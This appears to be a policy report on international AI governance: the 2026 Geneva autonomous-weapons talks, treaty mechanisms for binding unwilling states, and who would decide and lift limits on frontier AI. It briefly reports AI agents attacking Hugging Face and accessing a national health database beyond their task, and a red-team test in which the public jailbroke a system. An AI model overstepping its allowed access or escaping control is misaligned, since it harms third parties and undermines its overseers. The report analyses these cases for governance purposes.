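| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, an instrument or several instruments |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
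| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus |

Delegates adopted the last version. Jurist reported that the experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and will recommend only at the end whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. If they recommend a protocol, any party can block it.

The 2021 instructions already used the verb "elaborate", but its object has since changed from "possible measures" to "an instrument", which is some progress in five years. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward in a statement (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to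 more talks*). The UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by the end of 2026.

### Who blocked the treaty mandate

News reports differ on who was responsible for the collapse of the talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, blamed Russia for blocking formal negotiations. The Guardian also attributed the collapse to Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Jurist blamed both Russia and the United States, and Swissinfo, in an extract quoted by Ziegler, names the United States among the opponents.

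These reports are compatible if they describe different stages. The United States and Russia both opposed a mandate for a binding treaty and, in Løvold's account, both weakened the text during the week. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, the majority had given up its demand that the instrument be binding. Russia then reportedly rejected even the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Both countries therefore helped to defeat the treaty mandate, and Russia appears to have forced the final concession. None of these reports indicates that the United States would have accepted the two o'clock text. The decisive meeting was closed, and Løvold, who supports the treaty, relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

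The two governments gave different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), again citing the Guardian, reported that the US largely favoured leaving controls to individual states. Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law was enough and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It added that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

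### Was the wording to blame?

The opponents were not asking for better definitions, which suggests that wording was not the main obstacle. In Løvold's account, Russia had accepted the definition in September, but on the last night it objected to negotiating at all and to any mention of prohibitions. Its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, so no draft could have resolved its objections.

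Supporters were also able to settle their differences. In a November 2025 working paper (United Nations, 2025), a group of states wrote that the chair's text was already "a sufficient basis" for completing the experts' task. Human Rights Watch said much the same of the weaker September report in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). By then the main positions had been available as draft treaty language for two or three years.

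November's failure was therefore mostly due to states that didn't want a treaty. Wording played a smaller part, partly because such states can keep finding ambiguities to object to. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the September report at the last minute. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, was already reporting that US and Russian resistance endangered that report.

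But willing states would still have to agree on the wording, including whether the weather station is part of the weapon and whether ten seconds is long enough to judge a target. They could probably reach a compromise, as they did on chemicals. It is less clear whether the compromise would restrain anybody, because the draft bans they agreed on most readily were those that repeated existing law.

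### Going through the General Assembly

Supporters could leave the CCW and ask the General Assembly to start negotiations, since it decides by vote and no single country can block it. States did something similar in 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade and the General Assembly adopted the text by a large majority within a week. But a vote cannot make any state join the resulting treaty.

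The major military powers would probably stay out. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which also began in the General Assembly. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which governments negotiated outside the UN. That ban persuaded many other countries to destroy their stocks, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia. A state that gives up autonomous drones while its neighbour keeps them might eventually withdraw too.

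Moving the talks could also lose states that do not oppose new rules. China supports developing them within the CCW, and Britain called the convention "uniquely suited" to the subject. Russia, whose veto is the reason for considering another forum, said that discussing the subject anywhere else would be counterproductive. The 163 countries that voted in October asked the CCW to negotiate, and some might not join talks elsewhere.

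Løvold thinks states that are serious about protecting people should now negotiate elsewhere. A treaty without the military powers could still set common limits for its members and make it harder for non-members to buy parts from them. It would have the least effect on the countries that build the most advanced autonomous weapons. The alternative is to wait until 2028 for a text that any one of those countries could veto.

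## Can a state be bound by a rule it has not accepted?

If most of the world signed a treaty against building superintelligence and the United States stayed out, American developers could continue building it without breaching the treaty. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets out the basic rules for treaties, a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without that state's consent. Under Article 35, that consent must be express and in writing.

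Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, a state that does join a treaty must carry it out in good faith and cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking it. If the United States joined the ban and Congress later ordered the government to build a superintelligence, American courts would probably apply the newer law, but the country would still be violating international law.

Each state therefore has a veto over its own treaty obligations, though not over anyone else's. Governments have found ways to weaken that veto, mostly by getting a state to agree before anyone knows exactly what it will have to do.

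### Agreeing in advance to be outvoted

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It originally required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, which were common in refrigerators and aerosols, by the end of the 1990s. Within five years, the members replaced this requirement with a complete phase-out by 1996. They used Article 2(9), the adjustment clause, which lets them tighten a limit without writing a new treaty.

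Members receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, and they must first try to agree by consensus. If that fails, the proposal can pass with the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The clause, as quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, makes the result "binding on all Parties". It normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies members.

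Suppose 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote. A proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed countries. No single country can block it, but 20 developed countries voting together can, even if the other 130 members are in favour.

The 1987 version instead required the majority to represent at least half of the members' consumption of the controlled chemicals. An amendment in the records of UNEP, the UN's environment programme, replaced that test with the two separate majorities. If an AI treaty weighted votes by computing power, the United States could probably block any change on its own.

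The parties to the Montreal Protocol seem to have settled every adjustment by consensus, without needing a vote. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records the 1992 adjustments as binding on all parties, but no party had been outvoted. The possibility of a vote may still have helped, since a country that expects to lose has a reason to settle, but it is hard to know how much. There is no known case of a large country losing a vote under the clause and then obeying the result.

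The procedure is quick for a treaty. Members adopted a set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and most were due to take effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996). Eight months might still be too long for a compute threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would fall by a factor of about 4.6 in that time, so members would have to set the new limit well below the level that worried them when they voted.

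The clause covers only chemicals that the treaty already lists. The members needed a formal amendment to add hydrofluorocarbons in 2016, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly let a majority lower a ceiling on training but not add a ban on research. A member that dislikes an adjustment can also leave the Montreal Protocol on a year's notice, once it has been subject to the limits for four years.

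The European Union applies the same idea to most of its lawmaking. According to *Against Consent* (Guzman, 2012), the EU expanded majority voting after ten new members made unanimity too hard to reach. Today 15 of the 27 governments can usually pass a law with the European Parliament if they represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The AI Act went through this procedure, so its bans would have applied even to a government that voted against it. A government can escape EU law altogether only by leaving the Union, as the United Kingdom did.

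### Silence as acceptance

The International Health Regulations, which cover how countries detect and report disease outbreaks, rely on governments' inertia to bind them to new rules. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) can amend the regulations by a simple majority, and an amendment then binds every participating state that does not reject it by a deadline.

Governments adopted a large set of amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024, including a new, higher level of alarm for pandemics. They had until 19 July 2025 to object. The United States rejected the amendments the day before the deadline. It had already given notice that it was leaving the WHO, but the amendments would still have bound it if it had stayed silent. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, objected to vague wording and to interference with the country's right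 to make its own health policy.

It was easy for the United States to refuse the new regulations because it could keep the existing ones and did not need any other country's approval.

The health amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, about fifteen months after their adoption. The Council of Europe had adopted its AI treaty two weeks before the amendments, but that treaty binds only states that ratify it, and none had done so by December 2025. A government that took no action thus ended up bound by the health amendments but not by the AI treaty. The comparison is a little unfair, because the amendments changed a system that almost every country already belonged to.

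This method would suit the technical parts of an AI treaty, such as an annex of listed pathogens. It would be much less useful against a determined opponent, because a country with a large AI industry is likely to notice the deadline and object before it passes.

### The Security Council as a lawmaker

The UN Security Council can bind countries that object. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once the Council finds a threat to peace, it can order measures that all UN members must carry out. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The General Assembly, where every member country has a vote, can only recommend such measures.

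Countries other than the five permanent members cannot opt out of the Security Council's orders, and the UN Charter has no procedure for leaving the UN. Guzman treats this as law without consent. But every member promised to obey the Council when it joined, and Opinio Juris' *Andrew Guzman on the Problem of Consent in International Law* (2011) pointed out that one could equally call that consent. The disagreement is partly about words, because both descriptions fit a country that joined in 1945 and could not have guessed what the Council would order sixty years later.

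The Council has mostly used this power on particular conflicts. Guzman cites a count of 477 Chapter VII resolutions, only 21 of them from the Cold War, and notes that nearly all dealt with specific places and that they usually targeted small, weak or unpopular states.

Two resolutions were more like legislation, and neither had an end date or was confined to one conflict. Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required every country to criminalise financing terrorism and to freeze terrorists' money. Much of it came from a 1999 treaty that only a handful of states had ratified. Resolution 1540, from 2004, required every country to forbid private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials for them.

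Critics argue that the Charter set up the Council to deal with particular emergencies, and that fifteen governments have no authority to write permanent law for the rest. During the debate on Resolution 1540, India objected that the Council was taking on new legislative powers. The objection is more serious because no court routinely reviews whether the Council has exceeded its authority. Defenders reply that a threat to peace need not be tied to a particular place, and that treaty negotiations would have been too slow. The Council adopted both resolutions unanimously and most governments accepted them, so the dispute faded without anyone settling the legal question. Guzman thinks the Council's authority clearly has limits but finds it hard to say where they are.

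Resolution 1540 already covers one dangerous use of AI. A terrorist who made a virus would be breaking the laws that the resolution requires countries to have, whether he used a chatbot or a textbook. The Council could go further and require countries to make AI companies screen for such requests. The permanent members could accept Resolution 1540 because it restrained private groups and left their own nuclear weapons alone. A resolution on AI would probably, similarly, restrict terrorists and perhaps companies but not government projects.

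In July 2026, GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) gave some reason for optimism about such a narrow rule. It argued that the major powers were beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. The United States rejected international control two months later, which makes a resolution less likely but still possible, since a government that opposes a global regulator may still want every other country to imprison its bioterrorists.

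### The duty to prevent harm abroad

Some international law binds states without any treaty. Customary law grows out of what states generally do, if they do it because they believe the law requires it. Follesdal's *Significance of State Consent for the Legitimate Authority of Customary International Law* mentions an argument that treaties themselves rest on custom, since something has to make promises between states binding.

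The customary rule most relevant to AI is the duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. In an early case, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail that damaged farmland in the American state of Washington, although a private company ran the smelter. Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, traces the duty from that case to cyberattacks and argues that a state must also monitor for such harm. Otherwise a government could avoid responsibility by choosing not to find out what was happening on its territory.

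A state that leaves a treaty still owes any duties that customary law also imposes. In a 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice found that customary obligations are the same for all states, whether or not they belong to the climate treaties. The United States, for example, would still owe these duties after withdrawing from the Paris Agreement, according to a commentary from the University of Auckland.

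According to an analysis of the opinion by Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law, the care the duty requires increases with the probability and seriousness of the harm. A state must take reasonable steps, but it does not have to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. It fails to meet the standard if it ignores plausible signs of risk.

Lawyers have begun to apply this to AI. An article on AI agents in Just Security, an American law journal, concluded that states "arguably" have a duty of care when they allow agents to be developed and used on their territory. In the same journal, Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Walton argued that technology executives' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI (*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, 2026). The warnings could also matter for the existing duty, because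 the American government could hardly maintain that nobody had foreseen the risk after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed the Security Council.

If Australia brought a claim over the OpenAI agent that accessed its health database, it would need to show serious harm, and that the United States had failed to take reasonable precautions against a risk it knew or should have known about. Serious harm might be difficult to show if the agent did little damage. The American government could point to its existing criminal and regulatory powers as evidence of precautions, and lawyers would argue about whether it had used them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that the rules on responsibility and compensation for cross-border AI harm are still underdeveloped.

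Australia would also need a court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority in some way, and Guzman notes that the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council to have accepted that authority in general. Even a state that has done so can exclude particular disputes. Canada excluded certain fishing disputes two days before it passed a law that allowed it to board Spanish and Portuguese boats in international waters. Spain sued, and the court found that it could not hear the case.

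The duty of care is also much weaker than a ban, because a government could satisfy it with testing and supervision while development continued. If the evidence of catastrophic risk became strong enough, stopping development might be the only reasonable precaution, but no court has yet said so about any technology.

A customary ban on a kind of AI would need general support in practice, including from the countries that could build it. The nearest comparison, nuclear weapons, is discouraging. Although the General Assembly had repeatedly condemned the weapons, the International Court of Justice found no customary rule in 1996 that banned them altogether, partly because several powerful states had relied on them for decades.

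Even if a ban emerged, a state could escape it by objecting openly and consistently while the rule was forming. Guzman thinks this exception is too narrow to make customary law depend on consent, because a state may stay silent for reasons unrelated to agreement, and a new state has no chance to object. But the American government objects to international control of AI loudly and often, and would easily qualify for the exception.

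A few rules, such as those against genocide and slavery, allow no objection of this kind. They depend on acceptance by the international community as a whole, and no ban on AI development has anything close to that level of acceptance.

### The case against consent

Guzman argues that international law gives too much weight to consent. Requiring every country to agree blocks rules that would hurt a few countries slightly and help the rest enormously. In economists' terms, it allows only Pareto improvements, which leave nobody worse off. It rules out any Kaldor-Hicks improvement that leaves some countries worse off, even though the winners gain more than the losers lose.

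The earlier example of 100 countries, two of them running dangerous projects, shows what he means. A ban costs each of the two leaders 46 units (a gain of 50 less an expected loss of 4) and saves each of the other 98 countries 4:

98 × 4 − 2 × 46 = 392 − 92 = 300

The world gains 300, and the two leaders still refuse.

In theory the others could pay them. If each leader received 50, the cost would be 100, or about 1 unit for each of the 98 countries, and everyone would be better off. In practice each payer would prefer the rest to pay, and each leader could demand more than 50. Another country might even start a dangerous project hoping to be paid to stop. It is also hard to imagine what anyone could offer an American president who expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution.

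Another way around the problem is to make a treaty void unless every country joins. This works on a country that wants the treaty but hopes to avoid its burdens, because if it stays out, there is no treaty. As Guzman says, this approach fails when the holdout would prefer no treaty at all, as both leaders in the example would.

He takes seriously the usual defences of consent, including the argument that states may obey rules more reliably if they have agreed to them. But a rule that states sometimes break can still do good. His example is the law against war crimes, which nobody would repeal just because armies keep committing them. This argument is weaker for a ban on superintelligence, because halving the number of projects might only delay the same disaster, whereas halving the number of war crimes spares many victims. The delay could still be valuable if researchers used it to find a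 way to make the technology safe.

Another defence of requiring consent is that it lets a country protect itself from harmful rules by refusing them. Guzman agrees, but thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because refusal also blocks useful rules. He also rejects the idea that a rule needs unanimous support to be legitimate, since no parliament works that way. Other legal theorists question whether consent protects sovereignty, because if every state is free to act as it likes, each is exposed to its neighbours' choices.

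Guzman wants states to give more weight to "soft law", the recommendations and judgments of international bodies that influence governments without formally binding them. Applied to AI, this would mean expecting even non-signatories to answer to something like the Paris Declaration's safety standards. That could make refusal embarrassing, but it would not override it.

### Whom consent protects

In *The Decay of Consent* (2014), Krisch argues that states increasingly bypass treaties by acting alone, through informal groups, or through international institutions. He describes this trend more than he advocates it, and he worries that it leaves most countries with less control because the most powerful ones dominate the alternatives.

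That is the best reason for keeping consent as a default. A small country has little to bargain with except its consent, and if other states can bind it without that consent, they have less reason to listen to it. An informal arrangement on AI between the United States and China could decide how much risk everyone else has to live with and who gets to use the technology.

Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, doubt that weak countries had much control to lose, because they think powerful states could always get the consent they wanted. They quote the lawyer Joseph Weiler, who compared most states' consent to clicking "I Agree" on Microsoft's terms and conditions. They also think open disregard for consent may help the weak, because powerful states then have to give reasons for their actions and offer others a hearing. They warn against exaggerating the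 trend away from consent, which they attribute largely to the policies of George W. Bush's administration.

A state's consent to a rule can mean little, as in the 1990s negotiations on patents and copyright that Guzman describes. Developing countries had long refused stronger rules but accepted them as part of the deal that created the World Trade Organization. Guzman thinks they may have done so because they received better access to rich countries' markets, or because refusing would have shut them out of the new trading system. An AI treaty that made the supply of advanced chips conditional on membership could win signatures in the same way, but it would work much less well on countries that design the chips or are learning to make their own.

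Krisch's article also helps explain why one refusal can matter so much. He distinguishes between problems that one capable state can solve, problems that depend on everyone's combined effort, and "weakest link" problems, where the least careful participant determines the result. Ginsburg (2014), in *From Contract to Status*, replied that climate change is also partly a weakest-link problem, because factories can move to countries with looser rules. AI laboratories could do the same. A country that refused a ban would keep its own developers and might attract developers from other countries, at least if it could get enough chips.

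### A ban that a great power rejects

Suppose most countries support a ban on training models above some ceiling, and the United States, China or Russia opposes it. Whether the ban binds that country depends on whether it ever joined the treaty.

| Route | It never joined | It joined and now opposes a stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment by majority vote | Not bound | Bound, unless it withdraws |
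| Amendment with a right to reject | Not bound | Bound only by the old limit if it objects in time |
| Security Council decision | Not bound, because it can veto | Not bound, because it can veto |
| Customary duty to prevent harm | Must take care, but no ban | Must take care, but no ban beyond the treaty |

A permanent member can veto even a binding measure aimed at itself. The Council could impose the ban on India or Brazil over their objections, but not on any of these three.

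Of these routes, only majority adjustment could impose a specific limit on an unwilling great power, and it needs that power's agreement at the start. Supporters might begin with a lenient ceiling, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, and lower it later by vote. But American and Chinese negotiators would anticipate this and either stay out or insist on a veto over changes, which the MIRI draft gives them.

The United States accepted majority adjustment in 1987, but its chemical companies were well placed to sell substitutes for the banned products. No substitute for a frontier model would make up for losing the lead. A government might accept such a clause after a frightening incident, or if it believed its rival would be outvoted more often. It could still leave after giving a year's notice, which would give the other members time to respond, but the limit would then no longer apply to it.

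The duty to prevent harm binds a state even if the state refuses to accept it, and leaving a treaty does not end it. The duty gives other countries a legal basis for demanding precautions and for claiming compensation after a disaster. But it would not have defined the point at which OpenAI or the American government had to stop.

Which country refuses also matters. If only Russia rejected the ban, the treaty would still cover the two leading AI powers, and Russian developers are far behind them. If China refused, the United States would probably refuse too, for fear of falling behind. An American refusal would leave the most advanced developers outside the treaty from the start, and none of the routes in the table could bring them in without American consent.

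## Who would decide that a limit had been crossed, and when could it be lifted?

Suppose the United States had joined a treaty requiring developers to shut down any AI system that escaped their control. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, someone would still have had to decide whether the rule applied, and OpenAI could have argued that the agents were only finishing the test it had set them. A treaty can leave that decision to a formula, technical experts or a vote by its member states.

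A formula is the fastest because nobody has to meet, and once the treaty has fixed the number, governments have no decision-maker to lobby. But it cannot take account of anything the drafters did not foresee. Experts should be more accurate because they can examine the particular system. However, they need time and access, and governments and companies can put pressure on them or on whoever appoints them. States usually take longest and often vote with their allies, but they control the sanctions and the shutdown orders, so a finding they have voted for is more likely to lead to action.

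### An automatic trigger

The "snapback" clause in the Security Council resolution that supported the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came close to an automatic trigger. If a participant in the deal complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the UN's old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could then restore the sanctions with its veto, which normally blocks them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the Council's fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned a month after the complaint.

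The clause worked quickly, but countries still argued about who could use it. The United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and thirteen Council members objected that it no longer had the right. In 2025 Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions.

Whether a compute threshold had been crossed could also be disputed, because inspectors can only estimate the total compute used. Even an automatic rule therefore needs somebody to establish the facts.

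### A decision by one official

Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's director-general alone decides whether an event is an international health emergency, after consulting the government concerned and asking a committee of outside experts for advice. A government that detects a possible emergency must tell the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them.

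In July 2022, mpox, a viral disease, was spreading through dozens of countries. Nine members of the World Health Organization's committee on mpox opposed declaring an emergency and six were in favour, but the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. A binding committee vote would have prevented the declaration, and a vote of all the member states would probably have taken much longer.

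One official can also be slow. The WHO declared the West African Ebola outbreak an emergency in August 2014, more than four months after it came to light. The WHO may have been more cautious because critics had accused it of exaggerating the 2009 swine flu pandemic. A false alarm can therefore cause a needless halt and also make the decider hesitate next time.

Governments tolerate this arrangement partly because the recommendations that accompany a declaration are not binding. They would be more reluctant to let an official stop a training run worth billions of dollars. The MIRI draft comes close to allowing this, since the head of its technical body can tighten a limit for thirty days without anyone's approval. But the United States and China would appoint that official for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall him or her early. An official who wanted a second term would have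 good reason not to offend either government.

### A vote by states

At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a board of 35 member states decides whether a state is in non-compliance, by a simple majority of those voting. The agency's inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. They report any breach to the director general, who passes the report to the board. If the board finds non-compliance, it tells the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

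| Date | What the board decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Iran had not complied | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | To report Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2011 | Syria had not complied, and to report it | 17 | 6 | 11 |
| June 2025 | Iran had not complied | 19 | 3 | 11 |

An Iranian opposition group exposed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years later. The Council did nothing in Syria's case. Russia and China, which can veto its decisions, had voted against referring the case to it.

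A striking number of members abstained on what was supposedly a question of fact. Members knew their votes could lead to sanctions or worse, and many preferred not to take sides. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the 2025 vote. It had planned the attack well beforehand, but a government voting on a similar finding about an AI laboratory would also have to consider how others might use the finding.

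The United States alone could not have blocked a finding against OpenAI on a board like the IAEA's, but it could have vetoed any penalty in the Security Council.

### An inspection that goes ahead unless states stop it

The Chemical Weapons Convention is meant to prevent governments from delaying an investigation by failing to agree. Its *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out the following procedure for a "challenge inspection".

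1. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. It must explain its suspicion.
2. The request goes to the convention's Executive Council and its director-general at the same time. The director-general checks that it is in order and starts preparing.
3. The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.
4. The council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. This takes three quarters of all its members, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.
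5. The inspectors report the facts, and the council then considers whether the accused broke the rules and whether the accuser abused the procedure.

The council has 41 members, so 31 would have to agree within half a day to stop an inspection. Ordinary decisions of substance need a two-thirds majority, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. If an inspection needed that majority, or 28 votes, to go ahead, 14 members could block it by abstaining, whereas under the challenge procedure abstaining helps it go ahead.

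The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member has requested a challenge inspection or a formal investigation of an alleged attack under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. Members have instead asked for ad hoc missions to countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The organisation's staff cannot open an investigation themselves, as its director-general reminded the council (OPCW, 2025), so one begins only if a government is willing to accuse another.

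Governments have reasons not to make accusations. Explaining a suspicion may reveal how their spies work, and an inspection that found nothing would help clear the accused. An accuser that abused the procedure might also have to pay some of the costs.

Syria's case shows how long the ordinary route can take. In April 2020 the organisation's investigators blamed the Syrian air force for chemical attacks in March 2017. In July the council gave Syria a deadline to declare its remaining weapons. The director-general had to report within 100 days on whether it had done so, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. Syria did not comply. Only the convention's members could impose a penalty, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, they voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights.

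The MIRI draft uses the chemical treaty's term "challenge inspection" but reverses the rule about who has to agree. Its third article requires the Executive Council to approve such inspections, and the council acts by consensus. Under that article, China or the United States could block an inspection of one of its own data centres by withholding its vote. Inspections would be much harder to block under an AI treaty that copied the chemical procedure, although someone would still have to make the accusation.

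### What the existing AI bodies can do

The UN already has an expert body on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel, which Bengio co-chairs. Under the General Assembly resolution that created it, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members must summarise existing research in one report a year. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The panel may also publish briefs on specific topics, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its work excludes military AI.

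The panel would need new powers to decide whether anyone had crossed a limit. The resolution gives it no right to test a model, demand a developer's records or question staff, and its conclusions have no legal effect. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). If the panel had been responsible for judging the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, it might not have reported its findings until 2027.

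It would also need American support. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The American delegate said her government "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent, according to Inquirer Plus. The United States would presumably object more strongly to a panel that could halt a training run than to this one, which only writes reports.

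Government institutes that test AI models are better equipped for the technical part. Nine countries and the European Commission formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024; China was not a founding member. The members compare methods and run joint tests. But the institutes mostly rely on developers to share unreleased models voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office is an exception, since EU law lets it demand access. Each institute also answers to its own government. If the American and British institutes reached opposite conclusions about the same model, no treaty would determine which was right.

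Under an AI treaty, the institutes could test the model, an international panel could review their results, and states could decide on penalties. A short halt would have to begin before the states voted, or it might come years too late.

### Who has to prove what

The UN panel's preliminary report warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, according to the summary in beSpacific's *UN*. A treaty that made inspectors prove a model dangerous before stopping it would therefore often fail.

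The opposite rule would make the developer prove that its model is safe. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder version of this rule, under which an inspected state must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate that it has complied. Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model will never help a terrorist or escape its controls, so a strict version would amount to a ban. Negotiators could instead require stronger evidence from inspectors for longer restrictions. A failed test might justify a two-week pause, during which the developer would have to answer specific questions about the failure, but keeping the model off the market for a year would take more evidence.

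Some of the evidence may be secret. An intelligence agency might learn of an illegal training run from an informant it cannot expose, and the developer would have to answer the charge without seeing the evidence. The Security Council ran into this problem after September 2001, when it froze the assets of people it suspected of supporting terrorism. Those people had no court in which to challenge the decision, as the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen recounts in *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations. One of them, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, sued in the EU's courts, which in 2008 struck down the European measures against him because they violated his fundamental rights.

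The Council gradually gave way, starting in 2009 when it created an independent ombudsperson to review requests from listed people to be removed. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the Council's sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep the name or a member refers the case to the full Council. An AI treaty could have a similar reviewer with clearance to see secret evidence. The halt would probably have to continue during the appeal, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But the reviewer could have a deadline of a few weeks.

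Experts' financial interests can also cast doubt on a sound decision. The WHO kept the names of its swine flu committee members secret until the 2009 pandemic was over, to protect them from outside influence. It then emerged that some scientists who had advised the WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies. An independent review found no evidence that commercial interests had affected the WHO's decisions, but the secrecy had made the suspicion hard to dispel.

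The UN panel's members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Disclosure would be a weaker safeguard for a body that could halt a model. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the few companies that make them, or used to work for them and still own shares. Stopping one company's model also helps its rivals, so an expert could profit from either finding a danger or missing one.

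### Finke's conditions for relaxing a limit

Most drafters have written much more about imposing limits than about ending them. Finke examined eight sets of international agreements, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None specified conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

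His paper imagines that the NATO countries and China have capped the computation used to train AI. A "relaxation condition" is anything that would allow them to raise the cap, probably in several steps. He judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- accuracy, or whether the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen
- verifiability, or whether everyone can see that it has been met
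- preservation of sovereignty, or how much freedom it leaves each state
- precedent, or whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties

He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His grades are as follows.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed expiry date | Low | High | Medium | High |
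| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but the date is unrelated to whether AI has become safer. "Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects of AI. The parties care about progress in preparedness, but they would find it much harder to agree on when there had been enough.

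The council of experts that Finke considers could estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. It could instead judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, much as mathematicians judge solutions to the Millennium Prize Problems. This would be easier to verify and leave less room for disagreement with governments, but the list would have to contain the problems that turned out to matter.

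Finke describes a test that shows how a clear condition can mislead. Researchers paid people to try to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten cases. After 3,000 hours of attempts, none had succeeded in all ten, though many had succeeded in some. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found methods that worked in all ten. If a treaty had allowed a higher cap once no paid tester could succeed in all ten cases, the system would have met the condition and still been unsafe.

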